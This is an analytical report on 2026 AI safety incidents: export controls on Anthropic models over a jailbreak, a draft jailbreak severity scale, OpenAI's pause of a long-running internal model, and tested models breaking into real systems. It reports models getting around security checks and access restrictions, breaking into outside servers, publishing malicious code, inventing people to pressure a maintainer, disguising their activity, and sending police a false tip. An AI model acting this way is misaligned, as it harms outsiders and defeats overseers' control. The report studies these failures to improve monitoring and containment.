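The government may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report did not identify the group or explain how officials had learned of it. Nolan writes that Semafor reported a different suspicion, that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

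According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, and the company named in other reports denied having ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

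None of this is confirmed, but it would explain some odd features of the order. The order restricts both models by nationality, even though a jailbreak of Fable 5 works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. That restriction makes more sense as a response to foreign access. But officials may have used export law only because they had no direct power to stop a release.

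Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The company was already suing the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote on X that events kept proving the department right to have expelled Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

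### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

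Access to Fable 5 is hard to treat as an export because users never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who prompts the model sees neither its weights nor its source code, and that the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, so it would be strange to count a model's answers merely because they could be used to copy it.

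Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. That argument best fits particular answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already clearly covered it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

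The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals of every country. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". The letter left Anthropic to negotiate what it had to show before the models could return.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials seem to have disagreed about what they wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which the government demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which are probably impossible to build, but a US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough.

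Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if the worry was about who could use the models, because these users had been selected and the public had not. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

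The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique. At a 1% success rate, someone who made about 70 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards.

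The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocking against the classifier's benefit. Resilient Cyber's author triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and the service switched him to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, that weakens the case for the original order, because the department's own experts thought well of safeguards the department had judged inadequate.

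Anthropic's announcement also contained several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the testing
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and access to the new safeguards for independent tests
- dedicated staff and computing power for joint research
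- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It is unclear which, if any, the government had demanded. Most concern future models and would not have made Fable 5 safer on 1 July.

Independent testers tested Fable 5 again later that month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The results cover Fable 5 only after the fix, and they measure only the models' safeguards, not their underlying abilities.

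### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had shared a way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed a similar system for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It soon published a more detailed draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

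Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for expert-level output, or for help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets and types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
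- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

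Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores is reasonable if each point stands for a fixed multiple of risk, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying the risks, as with logarithms. This also explains the special rule for capability gain. A jailbreak that adds no capability would get zero if the factors were multiplied, but adding the scores would still give it points for being easy and well known.

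Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious then if it led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero. For the same reason, a jailbreak of the most capable model will tend to score higher than a similar jailbreak of a model a year behind.

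### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak and a universal one

The table applies the draft scale to Amazon's finding, as public accounts describe it, and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak that unlocks everything a Mythos-class model can do in a cyberattack.

| Axis | Amazon's finding | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if weaker models really can do the same | Top score |
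| Breadth | Low, since it worked on several flaws but unlocked one kind of task | Top score |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate, with simple wording but manual work afterwards | High if one prompt is enough, lower if it takes skill and many attempts |
| Discoverability | High, because the wording was simple and press reports soon described it | Zero while a trusted tester keeps it secret, top score once public |
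| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 if it gets the top score on every axis |

Amazon's finding gets the lowest level only because it scored zero for capability gain. If the harder experiment had shown that the jailbreak unlocked even a little of Fable 5's special skill, the assessors would have had to count the other three axes, and two of those scores were not especially low. Anthropic also called the jailbreak minor although it had produced exploit code. That is in some tension with Anthropic's own classification of cybersecurity tasks, published alongside the scale, which lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic can fairly answer that every model it tested could write the same code, but that answer again depends entirely on the comparison with other models.

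The universal jailbreak would be far more serious, and its level could rise suddenly without any change in the model. If a tester finds it and tells only Anthropic, it scores zero for discoverability and the company has time to prepare a fix. If somebody then posts it online, the score jumps and the company has almost no time to respond. A developer that waits for the top level could therefore act too late.

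The draft also gives little guidance on what a developer should do at each level. Anthropic has promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the protections would come when the harm was well under way. The published criteria set no level at which a developer should suspend a model or a government may order a suspension.

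### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic published the scale in July 2026, calling it an early draft that it was still working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, since a developer has an obvious interest in a low score. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, alert every affected developer and the relevant parts of government, and coordinate the fix.

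The response to a jailbreak can depend very little on its severity. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Amazon's much narrower finding reached the treasury secretary, and within about a day the government had ordered the restriction. Anthropic has since opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports.

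Resilient Cyber warns that the draft jailbreak scale has a gap similar to that of CVSS scores, which organisations used for years to decide which software flaws to fix first. CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system, and the US government no longer bases its repair deadlines on them. Jailbreaks also depend on context, because the same one is much more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. To account for this, developers would need to know where their models are running and what they can do there, but their customers have much of that information.

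## OpenAI's pause of a long-running model inside the company, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in a model that only its own staff could use, unlike GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, which were in public use when people found their faults. OpenAI paused the model, retrained it, added safeguards and then restored staff access. The main account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026.

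OpenAI had designed the model, which it did not name, to work on a problem alone for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI limited the model's use inside the company and monitored it. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed the behaviour that followed.

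### What the tests missed

The model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one internal exercise it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions on outside access, but this one spent about an hour finding a way past them and then posted its work.

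In another task, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the check. It told the user it was doing this and also wrote so in its reasoning.

OpenAI says that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss such behaviour. For example, if a model had a 1% chance of overstepping its instructions in each hour of work, a half-hour test would catch it about once in 200 runs, but a week-long run would have about an 80% chance of including at least one overstep (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸). The real difference may be larger, because OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

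The safeguards had a similar weakness. Many check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. A model can take a long series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. If it can keep trying after each refusal, it can also learn what the check misses.

### The pause and the repairs

OpenAI first paused all internal use of the model. This was easier than withdrawing GPT-4o because no customers depended on the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, took it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so hurt its own research. OpenAI did not say when the pause began or how long it lasted.

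The company then turned the failures into new tests, which put the model in similar situations. OpenAI reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but didn't say how large the improvement was. Few developers report whether better results on a safety test lead to safer behaviour in use, which is the most important thing to know about the test. A test built from an incident becomes less informative once the developer has trained the model to pass it. To find out whether the model has learned something general, the developer has to keep some incidents out of training and test on those.

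OpenAI also retrained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. Part of this training improved how well it remembered instructions, and the company says the retrained model stayed aligned through longer runs.

The largest change to the safeguards was a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI calls a trajectory, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done. Leaving the decision to the user is convenient when the alarm is false, but a second person would be a better judge of serious alerts because the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

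### Replaying past failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. This is harder than replaying chats, which OpenAI does to forecast how a new release will behave. Testers have to rebuild the files, tools and network the model was using, and one different action early on can change the rest of the run.

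OpenAI says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave three examples of these:

- The model started a second coding agent in a less restricted mode than the task needed.
- It explored other machines assigned to the same employee, and tried without success to get into colleagues' machines, for no good reason.
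- It issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

The last example shows why a developer should explain how it rates severity. A rating should depend on what the action could have done, since a timeout is a matter of luck. This action may deserve a low rating because the command could have affected only one machine, but OpenAI did not publish its severity scale.

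The replay is reasonable evidence that the safeguards improved on failures like those OpenAI already knew about, but it can't show how often they would miss a serious one. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, partly through chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A clean replay may therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never misbehaved. If testers ran 20 replays and the model misbehaved in ten, they would have tested the monitor only ten times. Even if it caught all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence.

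The replayed failures were also the ones that somebody had noticed. Of the two incidents OpenAI describes in most detail, one ended in a public post and the other included an explanation to the user. A monitor that catches a model acting this openly might still miss one that hides its actions. Thezvi worries that models may also be escaping for reasons they do not report, in which case nobody would hear of those escapes.

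It is also unclear whether OpenAI replayed the original model or the retrained one. If it used the retrained model, an improvement could have come from the training, the monitor or both. Running each model under both the old and new safeguards would separate the two effects.

OpenAI restored limited internal access several weeks before it published its account, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the first safeguards conservative, and later adjusted them to interrupt staff less often. OpenAI says the adjustments did not weaken the safeguards. That may be right, but the replay was run before at least some of the adjustments, so the company would need to rerun it on the adjusted safeguards to know.

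### The case for starting small

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can cover every behaviour, so a developer should begin with limited, monitored use and widen access as it fixes the problems it finds. This approach is known as staged release, and OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. The developer will probably see the same failures with or without staged release, but staging lets it find them while few people are using the model and it can still turn the model off.

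Limiting the size of a release can reduce the number of failures that happen before the developer responds. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes wrong, monitoring notices half of the failures, and the developer needs three days to respond. On average, two failures will have happened by the time the developer notices one, however many people use the model. Over the next three days, the developer can expect 1.5 more failures if there are 500 sessions a day, or 15,000 more if there are five million.

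This argument works well for failures that each do a little harm. It is much weaker if the first failure could be a disaster, because limiting sessions then only makes the disaster less likely in any given week. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

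Restricting a model to staff limits who can give it instructions, but not what it can access. The public could not use the model that posted to GitHub. For models that act on their own, a small release should therefore limit connections and permissions as well as the number of users.

### Objections to the restart

That post involved outsiders who had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. The company closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive world records cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The contestants gained a useful technique and nobody seems to have been hurt, but OpenAI could not have taken the information back if it had been harmful.

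Thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that it had mostly improved its ability to catch misbehaviour and done too little about the model's willingness to misbehave. Thezvi also doubted that forgotten instructions were the real problem, and the details support that doubt. Forgetting might explain why the model followed the contest's instructions over OpenAI's, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. In the other incident, the model wrote that it was working around a security check. Thezvi suggested that if such behaviour is common, the right response may be to abandon the training run and start again, since further training could teach the model to hide its intentions, but conceded that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

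OpenAI could answer part of this objection by publishing how often the retrained model still tries to get around restrictions. If attempts had become rare, the retraining would have changed the model's behaviour, though the model might also have become better at hiding them. If attempts were as common as before, the company would be relying almost entirely on the monitor. Dean Ball, who worked for OpenAI by then, called for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency rather than alarmism or complacency. OpenAI was unusually open about what had gone wrong, but it published no measurements of how well the repairs worked.

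*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, focuses on the decision to restart. OpenAI judged its own safeguards adequate against a standard it had not published. A search of developers' policies and research groups' proposals, done for the post with help from Claude, found many thresholds for when a developer must act but almost none for when it may resume. The exception was a scale for protecting model weights from theft. The policies typically ask a developer to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", which leaves open what level is acceptable.

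The new safeguards did not cover everything OpenAI did with its models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It said it had deliberately left these safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the paused model's case as a separate incident. The breach therefore isn't evidence that the safeguards failed, but it does show that "we have restored access safely" can be true of staff using a model for their work without applying to the same company's experiments.

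### What a restart should have to show

The Alignment Forum author wants developers to publish their criteria before they decide. A developer that has spent weeks on repairs, and whose staff want their model back, will find it easy to accept whatever result it gets. If it publishes the required result first, others can at least see whether it met the standard or changed it.

For this model, a criterion might have required testers to collect 300 episodes in which the model attempted something seriously harmful, and required the monitor to stop every attempt before it took effect. If the monitor did so, its miss rate would be below about 1% by the rule of three, provided that the episodes were independent and resembled real use. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the model makes such attempts. If it made ten a week, the monitor would miss up to one every ten weeks on average. That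 rate may be tolerable for a model confined to a few machines and far too high for one with access to the open internet. The criterion therefore needs to limit attempts as well as misses.

OpenAI probably didn't have 300 serious incidents to replay, so testers would have had to construct most of the episodes, which would also have let them include failures the model had not yet produced. People who had no part in designing the safeguards should construct some of these episodes, because designers tend to test for the problems they had in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. In early July, the company resumed cybersecurity tests after blocking one known route and rebuilding the affected system, but before it understood the wider problem. Its models found new routes within days.

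The restart test should also check that the developer can stop the model, because detecting a dangerous action achieves little if the model carries on. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in a later incident, on 20 September.

Alaga and Schuett's proposals, which the Alignment Forum author considers the closest thing to a solution, set a higher bar for resuming than for pausing. With a single bar, a developer could restart as soon as the evidence improved slightly, then have to pause again after the next small incident. A higher bar for resuming leaves a margin for error. But the proposals do not define adequate safeguards for each dangerous capability, so developers would still have to decide how high to set the bar.

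A permission to restart should also specify what it covers, including the model version, the safeguards, and the tools and networks the model may use. If any of these changes, the developer should repeat the relevant tests. The permission should also list the assumptions behind it, so that staff know when to pause again. OpenAI did something like this in September, after a model in training reached the public internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case, meaning its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident exposed a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

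Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach proved insufficient. This time, the company said during the pause that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming, in which people or models attack the system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were clearer than anything it had published about the earlier pause, but they did not specify how much red-teaming would be enough or what result would count as a pass.

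On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training. OpenAI had built offline environments for its models and used its strongest models to attack the barriers around them. It described the weaknesses the models found, including new paths to the internet. These attacks are better evidence for a restart than a replay of past failures, because the models were looking for routes that nobody yet knew about.

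## The 2026 incidents in which tested models entered real systems

Between July and October 2026, four developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had acted on real websites and computer systems during tests. Most of these were hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards, so they are only indirect evidence of how the public versions behave. But several of the same models were on sale or soon would be. The organisations running the tests often took weeks or months to notice the incidents.

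### Break-ins during hacking tests

In a common hacking test called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of information on a practice machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. As in other capability tests, they usually switch off the filters that would block the attempt. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which tested models entered real systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

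Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

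On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material to help them with the test. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

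The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases the models nearly succeeded.

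The table also includes a false police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not involve hacking.

| Model and date (2026) | On sale at the time? | Safeguards during the test | Harm | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | No | Cyber filters off | Broke into outside systems | About seven months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April or later | In pre-release testing | Cyber filters off | Took credentials and real data | Up to three months |
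| Claude Mythos 5, April or later | In pre-release testing | Cyber filters off | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Up to three months |
| Anthropic research model, April or later | No | Cyber filters off | Broke into one application | Up to three months |
| OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Prototype no, GPT-5.6 Sol probably | Cyber filters off | Broke into Hugging Face | Eight days |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July | Mythos 5 to selected organisations, GPT-5.6 Sol probably | Cyber filters off | None found | Up to three days |
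| Claude Haiku 4.5, July | Yes | Written limits that did not mention forms | False police tip | 72 days |

### Who noticed, and when

AISI was the quickest to respond because its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

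Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. By 24 July it had found three incidents, and the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything.

OpenAI's eight days are counted from the first breach of Hugging Face, but the company had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw models leaving messages for each other and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that the models had taken control of an internal software service. When testing resumed two days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant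 the messages between models were.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. Hugging Face had therefore disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

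### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 was an older, smaller model that Anthropic released in October 2025. Before the release, Anthropic tested whether the model would blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025).

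On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting forms.

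The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If investigators had received it, they might have wasted time on it or become more suspicious of an innocent person. The harm was small because of the spam check, not because of anything Anthropic or the model did.

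Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic says it was 8 October, and that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. In July, the company had contacted the organisations affected by the break-ins only three days after finding them. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They could hardly have discovered the source themselves, because an anonymous tip from a model looks like one from a person.

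Anthropic says Haiku 4.5 seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, and it would make the incident less worrying as evidence of the model's aims. But the police would have received the same false statement either way.

The tip was also unlike the break-ins because the usual safeguards would probably not have prevented it. Three polite sentences in a web form contain nothing that a filter for hacking is meant to block. Customers could already use Haiku 4.5, and one who gave it the same task and a web browser might have got the same result.

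The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude models ran commands on a university's server and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. One of these happened while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project, so the company could not attribute all of them to artificial tests. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

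### What the organisations changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company also paused its riskier training for several weeks. The company added a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to seal their environments, check that each task has a solution and tell the model explicitly what it may attack. Hacking tests resumed after these changes.

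After finding the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It said its new tools had blocked every case in the October report when tested on them, and that it was changing its training. The tip predates the August measures, so it is not evidence that they failed.

OpenAI announced stronger isolation of its research systems, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. AISI stopped the related tests, disabled its staff's access to the most capable models, and began building network controls and live monitoring.

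As far as their announcements show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withdrew or restricted a model that customers were using. Both argued that the safeguards on their public products would have stopped or detected the break-ins. Anthropic later tested this and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. A separate safeguard for models working on their own would have blocked two of the three.

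That is a good reason to leave Fable 5 on sale, but it does not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to selected organisations without cyber safeguards. On 31 August the company was still developing rules for how those organisations should contain and monitor it. Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI. The case for leaving it with those customers therefore depended on their own precautions and on Anthropic's belief that the behaviour was unlikely unless somebody had told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but many of them used it for security work, which can involve similar instructions.

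Google and Meta also confirmed incidents. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google said the model stopped each time, but the company did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. Too little is public about either case to compare the safeguards or how long each company took to notice.

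### The case against the test setup

Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures than model failures. It had told the models to attack a target, told them they were offline, and set no limits on where they could look. Realistic details are normal in these exercises, so a convincing website did not prove that the target was real. The models kept to the task and did not hide what they were doing.

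Outsiders largely agreed. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the main lesson was about containment, and that long-established security principles still decided the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* likewise blamed false information in the test rather than a model deciding to break out.

The test setup was a cause, because a sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. AISI's setup also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the models not to deceive real people, because it assumed their safety training made this unnecessary.

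OpenAI's environment was meant to be sealed, but the models found a way out. A test environment can be faulty because it leaves a route out open or because its safeguards are too weak to contain the model. In the second case, the model's capability matters as much as the quality of the safeguards.

### The case against the model

If a misleading setup were the whole explanation, a model should stop once the evidence shows that its target is real. Anthropic checked this by changing what the models could see and restarting them at various points in the original transcripts.

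Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation did little to change its actions, although it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model had stopped on its own in the original incident, but it continued in most of the reruns.

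By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. OpenAI's view changed similarly. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

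AISI's results also suggest that the model itself mattered, since several models faced the same challenge. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would exceed GPT-5.6 Sol by at least this much about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the runs were not fully independent: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. The other five models had no recorded violations, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each on average. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without any.

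AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, so Anthropic's point about a prompt that wrongly said there was no connection does not apply here. Mythos 5 also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, whereas Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. AISI is still unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

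Training may explain part of the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for that model's behaviour.

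Both explanations can be true, and each calls for a different correction. Sealing the test environment protects outsiders during the next test, but it doesn't remove a tendency that customers may encounter when they connect the model to their own systems. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a clear improvement, though 30% is still high. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment, so their rate in real systems could be much lower.

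### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

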